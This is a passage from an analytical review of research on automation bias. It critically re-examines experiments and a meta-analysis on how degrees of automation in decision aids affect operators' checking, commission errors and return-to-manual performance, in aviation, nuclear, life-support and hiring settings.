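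A pilot can make the same mistake without a suggestion. The one pilot who sketched his way to the eastern route chose each leg by looking only at the nearest storms and never compared east with west. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Another pilot who sketched went all the way around the eastern side of the storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Removing the computer's suggestions would have prevented some poor choices but caused others.

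### More checking when the aid also acts

In their 2002 experiment with the life-support simulation, Lorenz and colleagues instead compared an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended actions with one that also carried out those actions unless the operator vetoed them. Manzey and colleagues report that people using the second aid spent *more* time checking its diagnoses. They also managed faults better on their own when the automation failed completely, probably because they had kept up their own understanding of the system.

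This is the clearest result against the prediction that more automation reduces checking, but it is hard to interpret because the second aid waited a fixed time for a veto before it acted. Suppose it waits 40 seconds and a check takes 15. The operator can check the diagnosis during the wait without delaying the repair. With the first aid, the same check delays the repair by 15 seconds while oxygen drifts further from its target. A sensible operator would therefore check more with the second aid even if both seemed equally trustworthy.

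A shorter interval would reverse this. If the aid acted after ten seconds, the operator couldn't finish the check in time and would have to veto the repair or let it go ahead unverified. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the aid acting from the effect of how long it waited before doing so. Manzey and colleagues also mention strong practice effects, which complicate the comparison.

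In their own experiment, the most automated aid acted only after the student confirmed, so every second of checking delayed the repair. Students with that aid ordered repairs sooner than the other students and skipped more of the hardest checks. The two experiments used nearly the same task, so the difference between a veto and a confirmation may explain much of why their results were opposite. This is useful to designers because a waiting period gives people time to check and does little harm when a fault develops slowly.

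An aid that acts unless the operator vetoes it can also carry out a wrong action while the operator is busy elsewhere, which an aid that waits for confirmation would not do. Lorenz and colleagues could not measure how often this would happen, because their aid failed by stopping rather than by giving a wrong diagnosis. Their result is about checking and manual performance, so it doesn't count against the prediction about commission errors.

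### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the more automated aid added | How often the aid was wrong | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues | A suggested route | One flight in four | Pilots who took the poor route | 1, 3 and 4 of 10, too few to tell apart |
| Sarter and Schroeder | A recommended response | 30% | Handling of icing, including stalls | Larger loss with recommendations |
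| Rovira and colleagues | A recommended decision | 20% or 40% | Correct decisions | Larger loss with recommendations, if the aid was wrong 20% of the time |
| Manzey and colleagues | Recommended steps, then carrying them out | One fault in 19 | Students who followed one wrong diagnosis | No significant difference |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Carrying out the steps unless vetoed | No wrong diagnoses, only complete failures | Checking and manual performance | More checking with the aid that acted |

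Part of the disagreement disappears if we consider the step from informing to recommending separately from the step from recommending to acting. The experiments that found more harm from wrong advice all concern the first step, which also stands out in later pooled analyses. There is no comparable evidence that an aid misleads people more because it also carries out its recommendation.

But Manzey and colleagues tested the first step too and found almost no difference. This may be partly because every diagnosis in their task had its own repair, but that can't fully explain the result, because the icing task also had a standard response to each of its two ice locations. The students had also recently been trained on every fault, whereas the pilots may never have practised a tailplane stall and had much less time to think.

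The number of failures also matters. Each student in the life-support simulation met only one wrong diagnosis. Pilots in the icing and target experiments met several, so each pilot provided more observations, and researchers could compare how the same pilot handled accurate and inaccurate information. Those experiments could therefore detect smaller differences with similar numbers of people. Because the life-support simulation had little statistical power, its null result doesn't contradict their findings.

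After a few wrong answers, however, people know the aid is unreliable, so the experiment measures how well they cope with one they have reason to doubt. Few employers would keep an aid that was wrong 30% of the time. The life-support simulation is closer to a control room where the aid has always been right.

None of these experiments supports the full claim that people check more automated aids less carefully and therefore make more commission errors. Rovira and colleagues, like Sarter and Schroeder, found that wrong recommendations did more harm, but neither study showed that people had checked less. Layton and colleagues recorded what pilots looked at and found that those who most often took the poor route had compared the most alternatives. A recommendation may mislead people by giving them a default to fall back on, even when they have looked at everything they need. If so, asking them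 to open more readings would help less than asking them to form their own plan before they see the aid's.

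## Does the pattern hold across studies and among professional operators?

Most experiments on degrees of automation are too small to settle much on their own. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

They were testing a broader claim than the prediction about checking. The claim is that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wrong advice is one kind of failure, so the claim should cover commission errors, but the pooled results are mostly about a different kind.

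### How the researchers combined the experiments

Meta-analyses normally average effect sizes, but the original papers rarely reported them, so Onnasch and colleagues used statistical significance instead. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by results, giving conditions the same results rank if they did not differ significantly. They then measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1.

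Tau compares conditions two at a time. If only the results contain ties, the formula is

τ = (pairs where more automation did better − pairs where it did worse) / √(all pairs × pairs without a tie).

The life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues had four groups, which make six pairs. In routine performance, the students without an aid came last, the two less automated aids tied, and the most automated aid came first. Five pairs favour more automation and one is a tie, so

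τ = 5 / √(6 × 5) = +0.91,

which is the value in the meta-analysis.

For return-to-manual performance, the published value fits a comparison of only the three groups that had used an aid. The group with the most automated aid did worst and the other two tied, so

τ = −2 / √(3 × 2) = −0.82.

Manzey and colleagues called their evidence for this seemingly dramatic loss weak. Coding differences as ranks gives a small significant difference the same weight as a large one.

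The coding also counts some real differences as ties. With 14 people per group, a real gap between 40% and 60% would count as a tie about four times out of five. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the trends within experiments for this reason. They also gave every experiment the same weight, regardless of how many people took part.

### What the averages show

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | One-sided p-value |
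|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.11 |

The benefit to routine performance is well supported, but the other results are much less secure. The p-values are one-sided, so the researchers tested only for an effect in the direction they expected. A two-sided test would give about 0.06 for return-to-manual performance and 0.10 for situation awareness. For workload, Onnasch and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.056, but their test statistic (t = −1.28 from 12 experiments) corresponds to 0.11.

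The lumberjack effect is about a trade-off between routine performance and return-to-manual performance, so the most informative experiments are the eight that measured both. In six of them, more automation had a better effect on routine performance than on return-to-manual performance. One showed no effect on either, and one showed the reverse pattern. Onnasch and colleagues counted eight out of nine in the predicted direction, but their published coefficients don't support that count.

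### Where the commission errors went

The return-to-manual measure covers only total breakdowns of the aid. An operator who works very well alone after a breakdown could still have followed the aid's wrong advice before it.

In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues treated commission errors only as a sign of poor situation awareness, grouping them with omission errors, questionnaires, and tests that interrupt the task to ask people what is going on. They reasoned that someone who follows wrong advice can't have realised that it was wrong. That is usually true, but one student in the Berlin follow-up experiment correctly reported the evidence against the diagnosis and had followed the diagnosis anyway. The grouping also makes it circular to explain commission errors by a loss of situation awareness, a popular explanation, because the errors are already counted as that loss.

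The coding of the four-group experiment shows how much this matters. Commission errors did not differ significantly between its three aids, and the most automated aid produced the fewest. Yet the meta-analysis lists a coefficient of −0.71 for situation awareness in this experiment, which makes it look as if awareness fell sharply with more automation.

The likely reason is the group without an aid. Only one of its 14 students misidentified the fault that the aid got wrong for everyone else. If that group ranks first and the three aids tie, three of the six pairs count against automation and the other three are ties:

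τ = −3 / √(6 × 3) = −0.71.

A value of −0.71 would also result if the most automated aid had come last and the other three groups had tied, but commission errors did not follow that pattern. The three aids tied with one another, so the value most likely reflects the difference between having an aid and not having one.

The icing experiment by Sarter and Schroeder and the targeting experiment by Rovira and colleagues have the best evidence that wrong recommendations do more harm, but they contributed even less. Onnasch and colleagues counted both towards the benefit to routine performance and used neither for return-to-manual performance or situation awareness. No average in the table includes the stalls and wrong choices that followed bad advice.

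The meta-analysis supports the claim that more automation helps in routine operation and, less strongly, the claim that people then find it harder to take over. It does not estimate how commission errors change with the degree of automation, and it has no separate measure of verification. It is therefore not evidence for either part of the prediction that people check more highly automated aids less carefully and so follow wrong advice more often.

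### The boundary between informing and recommending

The best-known result of the meta-analysis comes from a subset of six experiments, each of which included at least one aid that only gave information and at least one that also recommended or carried out actions. In this subset, the average correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with return-to-manual performance fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once an aid takes over the choice of action. They suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep a better understanding of the system, and recommended leaving operators some part in deciding and acting wherever manual performance is a serious concern.

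Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance: the four-group experiment (−0.82) and the sleep-deprivation experiment (−1). The two values average −0.91. The same researchers ran both experiments at one Berlin laboratory, and 74 people in total had an aid.

Neither experiment shows the loss occurring at this boundary. In the four-group experiment, the loss appeared only when the aid also carried out the repair. The sleep-deprivation experiment tested no aid with a level of automation between diagnosis and full implementation, so it can't show which step caused the loss. These results fit the idea that people get worse at work they no longer do by hand at least as well as they fit the idea that choosing an action keeps people alert.

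The boundary may still matter for wrong advice, as the icing and targeting experiments suggest, but the −0.90 adds nothing to that evidence.

### Do professionals behave like students?

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that results differed between students and experts, but with three expert experiments they could have detected only a very large difference.

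Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who studies nuclear operators at the Halden project in Norway, suspected that the pattern came from simple laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, picked out the four pooled experiments whose people and tasks were closest to real work. They were by Calhoun, Draper and Ruff, by Cummings and Mitchell, by Metzger and Parasuraman, and by Sarter and Schroeder. These are their coefficients in the meta-analysis, with a dash where there is none:

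| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues | Military personnel new to the task | −0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | Military personnel | 0 | – | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder | Commercial pilots | +1 | – | – |

No experiment in the table shows that more automation worsened performance when the automation failed. But a zero means only that the researchers found no significant difference, and some samples were tiny. Calhoun and colleagues had six participants. Cummings and Mitchell had three people in each condition, but performance still tended to be worse with the most automated system (p = 0.07).

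The last row is more misleading. It records that the pilots did better with more automation when the displays were right, but omits the extra harm from wrong commands. These pilots were professionals in a realistic simulator, and they showed exactly the kind of harm that the table appears to rule out. Jamieson and Skraaning took their numbers from the meta-analysis and repeated its omission.

### Eight nuclear crews and a stuck valve

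In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect using data from an experiment that the Halden laboratory had run in 2002 for another purpose. The participants were licensed operators working in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which models the whole plant.

Eight three-person crews each completed four scenarios. They followed written procedures, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. Every crew worked under all four conditions, so differences in ability between crews do not bias the comparison.

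Each scenario began with a routine test of the system that relieves pressure in the reactor. The test took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One relief valve then failed to close, and the procedure system could not go on to its next step. The crew were supposed to stop the loss of coolant by closing a second valve, called a block valve. A disturbance followed, such as a leak or an electrical fault, and then the reactor shut down automatically. The disturbance and the shutdown both involved the pressure relief system again, so the stuck valve kept causing problems until somebody dealt with it.

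The degree of automation did not significantly affect how quickly the crews responded, how well they handled the fault, or how heavy they found the workload. Their situation awareness scores rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The trend explained about 30% of the variation in the scores (p = 0.01).

The operators' opinions were less favourable. With more automation, they rated their cooperation with the system as worse and felt further out of the loop. In their 2018 slides, Jamieson and Skraaning marked the out-of-the-loop result as support for the lumberjack model, but in the published paper they concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

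### The dispute over the experiment

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues, all defenders of the lumberjack effect, criticized the study in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis. The four argued that the experiment used the wrong kind of failure, measured situation awareness poorly, had too few crews and did not measure routine performance. They also argued that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the operators' ratings. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and defended it at greater length in 2024.

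The valve stuck, but the procedure system worked as designed. Wickens and colleagues wanted a test in which the procedure system itself disappeared, suggested a wrong step or failed to report a critical condition. A working system that helps people manage faults might well make them better at it. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the automation could not continue because of the stuck valve, and that operators regard any loss of automated support as a failure. One of their sharpest critics in 2024 agreed with them on this point, arguing that many real automation failures start in the equipment.

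Both descriptions are reasonable, but the objection is decisive for commission errors because nobody in the experiment received wrong advice to follow. The stuck valve tested whether crews noticed and handled a fault in the plant. Even a completely reliable null result would provide very little evidence about whether professionals follow a wrong diagnosis more often when their aid is more highly automated.

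To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked operators at the end of each scenario to rate the importance of eight process parameters, such as temperatures or pressures, and scored whether the ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators could also score well by using general knowledge of the plant.

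Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no measure of situation awareness has been properly validated for process control. They had designed the questionnaire as a practical substitute for an earlier Halden eye-tracking measure of whether operators looked at the most important displays. In two studies, the correlation between that earlier measure and a more conventional test had a magnitude of about 0.5, which supports the eye-tracking measure but not the questionnaire that replaced it. Their point about fairness was stronger, because the meta-analysis had accepted several kinds of error as indirect measures of awareness.

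Another weakness is that crews answered the questionnaire at the end of a scenario, when they may already have worked out what went wrong and rated the parameters in that light. Crews that took ten minutes to understand the fault could score as well as crews that understood it at once. Jamieson and Skraaning countered that the stuck valve had challenged the operators throughout, so they weren't recalling one isolated event. Even so, the rise in scores is weak evidence that automation improved awareness while crews were still working out the fault.

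Wickens and colleagues thought that the expert operators' ratings of how out of the loop they felt deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the model predicts performance, workload and awareness, not how people feel about the automation. Operators might dislike an unfamiliar system for many reasons. That reply is fair, but the published claim of *no* support for the model still looks too strong. Given the ratings, crews may also have kept up their performance by working harder to follow what the system was doing, even if the workload scores didn't show it.

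With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is more than about 1.1 times its standard deviation across crews. Many serious effects are smaller than that. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that their study may have had low statistical power for response time and task performance, and added comparable data from two more scenarios in the same series. The effects were still far from significant (p = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance), and the researchers estimated that the enlarged analysis had 94% power.

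This is their strongest reply. However, statistical power is calculated for an assumed effect size, so 94% power rules out an effect of that size but not every smaller one. A confidence interval for the difference between the least and most automated conditions would be more useful, because it would show a plant manager the largest loss still compatible with the data.

Another critic objected that every scenario had a stuck valve, so a crew that had met one would probably expect another, and the last three scenarios might provide little evidence of how crews handle a first, unexpected failure. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the solution was far from obvious. Crews varied a great deal in whether and when they thought of the block valve, and some never solved the problem. This rebuts the claim that the task had become too easy, but expecting trouble could still have made the crews equally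 watchful in all four conditions.

The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. An earlier experiment in a French nuclear simulator did. Jamieson and Skraaning reported in their slides that people worked more efficiently with automated procedures and that automation had no effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. If that held generally, designers could have the benefits of automation without the drawbacks. But the degrees of freedom in their analysis imply only six participants. Most of them were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they were free to ignore the procedure system.

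Given these objections, the nuclear experiment is modest evidence that performance does not fall greatly when equipment fails under an automated procedure. Wickens and colleagues also claimed less in their reply than its title suggests. They called it an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds in control rooms.

### Can anyone measure the degree of automation in a real plant?

Jamieson and Skraaning's more basic doubt came from reanalysing an experiment that the Halden laboratory ran in 1998. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified its six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm these judgements using the simulator's records of how many controllers, protection systems and automatic programs had been active, for how long, and how often operators had taken over by hand.

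The researchers could not reproduce the experts' classification. Almost any scenario could come out as highly or hardly automated, depending on which index they used. They concluded that in real work the amount of automation may be inseparable from the work itself. For example, a serious fault triggers more automatic protection and also gives the crew more to do.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, went on to question whether such scales help designers. The overall level of automation is hard to judge for a whole power plant, where hundreds of automatic devices run at once, but this is much less of a problem for a single decision aid. If one version names a fault and another also recommends a repair, the second plainly does more. The prediction by Manzey and colleagues concerns aids of that kind.

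The same slides describe a 2009 experiment that looked for out-of-the-loop problems. Automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the performance data for signs that crews had lost track of the plant, and experts narrowed these down to 17 probable episodes. After studying these episodes, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the losses they had expected from high automation were absent. The experiment had no less automated condition for comparison, so it is better evidence of how common such lapses are than of whether automation increases them.

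### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument over the stuck valve grew into a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. In its lead article, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly to test models of human performance. They reviewed three aviation safety events and sorted automation failures into types:

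- **Elementary failures**, where a single automated function stops working or produces bad output.
- **Systemic failures**, where the automation may work as designed but something around it goes wrong, as when a faulty sensor feeds it false data.
- **Breakdowns between people and automation**, where the design misleads the operator, for example through a hidden mode.

They listed slips and misconceptions by people and organisations separately. They thought experimenters had relied too heavily on sudden, unexplained losses of function, although accidents often involve systemic failures. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, false sensor data triggered an automatic function that the pilots could not overcome.

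Fifteen commentaries followed, and many argued for different boundaries. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) offered a complementary classification. *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* (Cooke) placed failures in a wider system of several people and machines. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) discussed the limits of the concept once the boundaries of the system expand. Skraaning and Jamieson worried that a definition broad enough to include every bad outcome would be impossible to test, but they noted that no commentator defended the failures usually chosen for experiments as realistic.

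One critic raised the most practical objection, that nobody had shown people respond differently to the different types, so the classification might not help predict errors.

How much verification helps probably depends on what caused the aid's error. Suppose a hospital aid wrongly diagnoses a fall in blood pressure because its software misreads a correct measurement. A doctor who looks at the measurement can catch the mistake. If the sensor is faulty instead, the doctor sees the same false value the aid used and confirms the wrong diagnosis, unless other evidence is checked too, such as another instrument or the patient. In the life-support simulation, the readings always exposed the wrong diagnosis. In an experiment with a systemic failure, such as a faulty sensor, people could make commission errors even after checking everything available to them, and more checking of the same kind would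 not prevent these errors.

Another commentator pointed out that experiments usually spread failures at random over a session, so people can learn only how often an aid fails. Aviation and defence workers learn when it tends to fail, and can check more at those times. A highly automated aid might therefore be safer in practice than the student experiments suggest, as long as its failures follow a pattern that people have had the chance to learn.

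### Who has to prove what?

Part of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Skraaning and Jamieson think that anyone who predicts a loss in control rooms should demonstrate it there. They read the lumberjack model as a universal prediction, so they think several realistic experiments without the effect count heavily against it. The critic who doubted their classification replied that automation makes certain problems more likely, and that whether they appear in a given experiment depends on competing tasks, display design and training.

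A claim about probability still predicts an average difference, so experiments can count against it, although a study of eight crews provides only weak evidence. It would be more useful if the model's defenders said in advance which conditions should remove the effect. Otherwise, they can explain away any null result by attributing it to a well-designed display.

The critic also cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and classified 58% of them as cases where crews were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These were experienced professionals in real aircraft, so the problem exists outside the laboratory. But the list has no comparison group, so it can't show how many similar events would have happened with less automation, or how many accidents the automation prevented. A loss of awareness also doesn't show that a crew had followed wrong advice.

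The Halden researchers have since turned to the failures they consider neglected. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, described a compact laboratory where individual operators run a simulated small modular reactor while researchers study how they respond to systemic failures, such as automatic systems working against each other. IFE (2024), the Norwegian institute where Skraaning works, lists a second experiment in this series in a programme for May 2025.

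The basic question about professionals was still open in July 2026. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) asks whether safety analysts can still assume that operators can intervene after a long period of monitoring alone. He expects operators' work to shift further from manual operation to monitoring and review, and wonders whether a generation that has only ever reviewed a machine's work will be able to review it well.

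### Evidence from driving

Researchers can also study monitoring outside the laboratory control room, in partly automated cars. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. Researchers can record where drivers look and how often they turn to other tasks.

In a 2025 meta-analysis of glances and side tasks under partial automation, Vasta and Biondi found no single consistent pattern. This would be expected if people use the attention that automation frees in different ways. Some may look at their phones, while others scan the traffic more widely, much as the airline pilots in Casner and Schooler's study used some of their freed attention to think ahead.

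Driving is also only a partial comparison. A driver who looks away and misses a hazard makes something closer to an omission error. The car seldom presents a diagnosis that the driver could check and then accept or reject. Comparing partial automation with manual driving also shows the effect of introducing automation, rather than the effect of having an aid that already diagnoses begin to recommend or act. Even a clear increase in glances away from the road would therefore be evidence that drivers monitor automated cars less, but would not show how often people follow wrong advice.

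## What changes checking when the degree of automation stays the same?

Many experiments keep an aid's role fixed and vary something else, such as how often it fails or who has to answer for mistakes. They can test the explanations behind the prediction about the degree of automation, though not the prediction itself. For example, if people skip checks because other tasks compete for their attention, they should stop skipping them when those tasks are removed.

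### Competing tasks and steady reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran that test in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people took part in two experiments using a PC flight simulation. In the first, they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which people were supposed to catch themselves.

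The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people, either high or low, and switched between a high and a low share every ten minutes for others. People with the constant routine detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people with the changing routine. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

The average quality of the automation can't explain the gap, because the changing routine alternated between the same two levels. People apparently relaxed when the automation behaved consistently, even though it kept failing. Learned carelessness could produce this result, because people don't learn to be more careful from failures they don't notice.

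In the second experiment, people only had to monitor. They detected nearly all of the malfunctions the routine missed, and it no longer mattered whether the routine's reliability changed. This strongly supports the attention explanation, at least for monitoring. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman extended the work to automation that failed only once in a session, which is closer to real equipment. People with several tasks often missed the failure, more often late in the session than early.

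Both studies concern omission errors. Participants checked the aid by monitoring a few gauges and did not have to judge whether a diagnosis was right. The finding about changing reliability is also of little direct use to designers, who are unlikely to make an aid less reliable every ten minutes to keep people alert.

### What people learn from a failure

A more practical approach is to let people experience failures in training. Bahner and colleagues tried this with 24 engineering students (one later excluded for ignoring instructions) who had action selection support in the life-support simulation. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid missed two faults for half of the students and detected all ten faults for the other half. Every diagnosis it gave in training was correct.

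The students then worked for 100 minutes and met 14 faults. The aid stayed silent on the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Missed alarms in training | No failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 2 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 2 of 11 | 2 of 9 |

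Missed alarms in training made students watch the system more closely between alarms, and far fewer of these students overlooked the first fault that later occurred without an alarm. Students trained without missed alarms caught up by the second such fault, so they seem to have learned as much from one missed alarm after training as the others did from two during training.

Once an alarm came on, the training made no difference. Students in both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, and 17 of the 23 students followed the wrong diagnosis, with nearly equal proportions in the two groups.

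The comparison of commission errors is weaker than it looks, because the wrong diagnosis came last. By then every group had experienced the aid failing to report two faults. The checking scores don't have this problem, because they come from the first nine faults, before the aid failed in the test.

An experiment by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey, first presented in 2006, did the reverse. Students who received wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that the aid could fail. But they didn't look at the system any more often while the aid reported no fault. Only about a fifth of the 24 students followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, too few to show whether the training also prevented errors. The follow-up to the four-group experiment suggests that it might, because an early wrong diagnosis preceded fewer commission errors there.

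The benefit is this specific partly because the students drew a sensible conclusion. When an aid misses two faults out of ten but correctly diagnoses the other eight, people have reason to doubt that no alarm means no fault, but not to doubt the diagnoses. The two checks are also separate habits, so practising one gives no practice in the other. To catch a missed alarm, a student has to look at the system when nothing seems to be happening, whereas catching a wrong diagnosis means delaying a repair while oxygen drifts out of range.

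This counts against the idea that a single level of trust in a machine determines how much people check it. Bahner and colleagues note, however, that Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust did spread between separate functions of a system, so distrust may not always be limited to one function. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function an aid performs. This is harder when the aid also recommends and acts, because it can fail in more ways.

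The experiment also supports the link between poor checking and commission errors. On the first nine faults, students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the necessary readings, while those who later followed it had opened 49%. Only about a fifth of those who followed it had opened everything they needed, so most of the students who made the error had checked incompletely, unlike in the later four-group experiment.

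### Does it help to make people accountable?

If people check less because they share responsibility with the machine, making them answer for the result should make them check more. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students doing the flight task that they would have to justify some part of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as tracking, did not reduce these errors. So people seem to put more effort into whatever they will have to justify, and an employer who asks staff to justify delays could get less checking.

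When Mosier and colleagues studied airline pilots, however, telling them that they would be accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they searched the data afterwards. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter's instruction adds nothing.

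Skitka found a similar pattern in the flight task. Among 39 students with the aid, those who agreed more strongly that it let them offload responsibility tended to make more commission errors, with a large correlation of 0.66. But the students answered after they had finished, and some may have been describing how they had worked rather than why. Another correlation has the same problem. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives tended to follow fewer of them (−0.44). Their doubts may have made them careful, or they may have noticed more wrong directives because they were already checking.

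### A second person, a prompt or a warning

Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. If one student follows 60% of an aid's wrong directives, two students who check independently, either of whom can stop the error, would both miss only 36%. The sample was large enough that a gap of that size would likely have shown.

The two students in a pair were not independent, because both saw the same message from the same aid. The co-pilots' attention was also divided, because they had 75 multiplication problems to solve. Sharing the task may have made each student less careful. In an earlier experiment that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

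Professional crews did no better in an experiment that Mosier and others published in 2001. Errors persisted with two pilots in the cockpit, and training did not reduce them. Skitka describes a parallel study of professional crews at NASA, apparently this same experiment, that included no pilots flying alone. If so, the experiment can't show whether a second pilot reduces errors.

Skitka's experiment also compared three sets of instructions:

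| What the experimenters told the students | Wrong directives followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| They must check every directive | 3.31 |
| They must check every directive, and people tend to over-rely on such aids in two specific ways | 2.59 |

Skitka concluded that explaining the problem reduced commission errors but that ordering students to check did not. The evidence is weaker than the published F of 12.80 for the effect of instructions suggests, because the averages and standard deviations imply an F of about 3.8 (p ≈ 0.03). On those figures, the group given the explanation clearly differs only from the first group. The order to check may have helped a little, and the explanation may have added a little more. Even after the explanation, students followed 43% of the wrong directives, and none of the instructions affected omissions.

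Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, which had no effect. Because the prompt appeared whether the aid was right or wrong, it couldn't help them decide when to check. The continually updated confidence display that helped pilots deal with icing could inform that decision.

### Warnings and responsibility in hiring

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, compared a warning about errors with a reminder of responsibility. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to imagine working in human resources and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. An AI dashboard rated the applicants. For each job, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated another because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

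One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

Kupfer and colleagues report that the warning increased checking but the reminder of responsibility did not. People in the responsibility group were more likely to say they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible, but the software recorded no increase in checking.

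The record for the first job also complicates the result for the warning. These are the averages that *Check the box!* gives:

| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on detailed applicant pages | 12.5 | 22.1 | 14.5 |
| Seconds on detailed applicant pages | 48 | 74 | 55 |
| Seconds on applicant overviews | 234 | 121 | 207 |

People with the warning opened more details than people with basic instructions, but spent only about half as long on the overviews. Across all the individual pages, including the applicants' chatbot interviews, they spent 231 seconds compared with 310. So the warning changed where people looked, but whether they checked more is debatable. They might have become more efficient, going straight to the pages where they expected errors.

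People who spent more time checking the overviews or detailed pages tended to choose a larger number of suitable applicants, with correlations ranging from 0.28 to 0.43. But conscientious people may both check more and choose better, so these correlations don't show how much a given person would gain by checking more.

The researchers also varied the display. Half of the participants saw one overall matching score per applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People who saw the single score spent less time on the opening page, and Kupfer and colleagues recommend showing less condensed data. But this is weak evidence that a condensed display discourages verification, because one number takes less time to read than three, and participants had to open other pages to find the errors.

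### How hard the check is

People in the hiring experiment had no second task to distract them, which raises the question of whether automation bias requires competing tasks. Researchers who study monitoring have mostly thought it does, and competing tasks are central to Parasuraman and Manzey's integrated model.

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, and rated how complex it was to verify the automation in each task. They found automation bias even in people who had only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the automation's output was hard to verify. Lyell and Coiera suggest that total mental load matters more than the number of tasks.

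That would reconcile their review with the monitoring experiments. Someone with nothing else to do can easily watch a few gauges. A radiologist checking a computer's reading of a scan also has only one task, but has to examine the whole scan again to do it. A check can be so demanding that people cut it short even when they have no other task.

The review can show that bias occurs without competing tasks, but not how often. It included only studies in which people with automation made errors, so it would have left out any complex single task that people performed perfectly. Diagnosis and complex verification also tended to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters. Few of the studies tested the bias statistically against a control condition.

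A team that included Lyell and Coiera tested this explanation directly and did not find support for it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed drugs in simulated cases, using software that sometimes gave false alerts or failed to warn of a real danger. Neither the complexity of the case nor interruptions affected automation bias. Students acted on 66% of false alerts in simple cases, 54% in simple cases with interruptions and 52% in complex cases, so these errors were, if anything, most common in the easiest condition.

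A complex case can still be simple to check. A patient may take many drugs, yet one line in a reference book may be enough to check whether an alert about one of them is right. The four-group experiment more directly varied how much work checking took, and students did skip slightly more of the hardest checks.

### Which explanations gain support?

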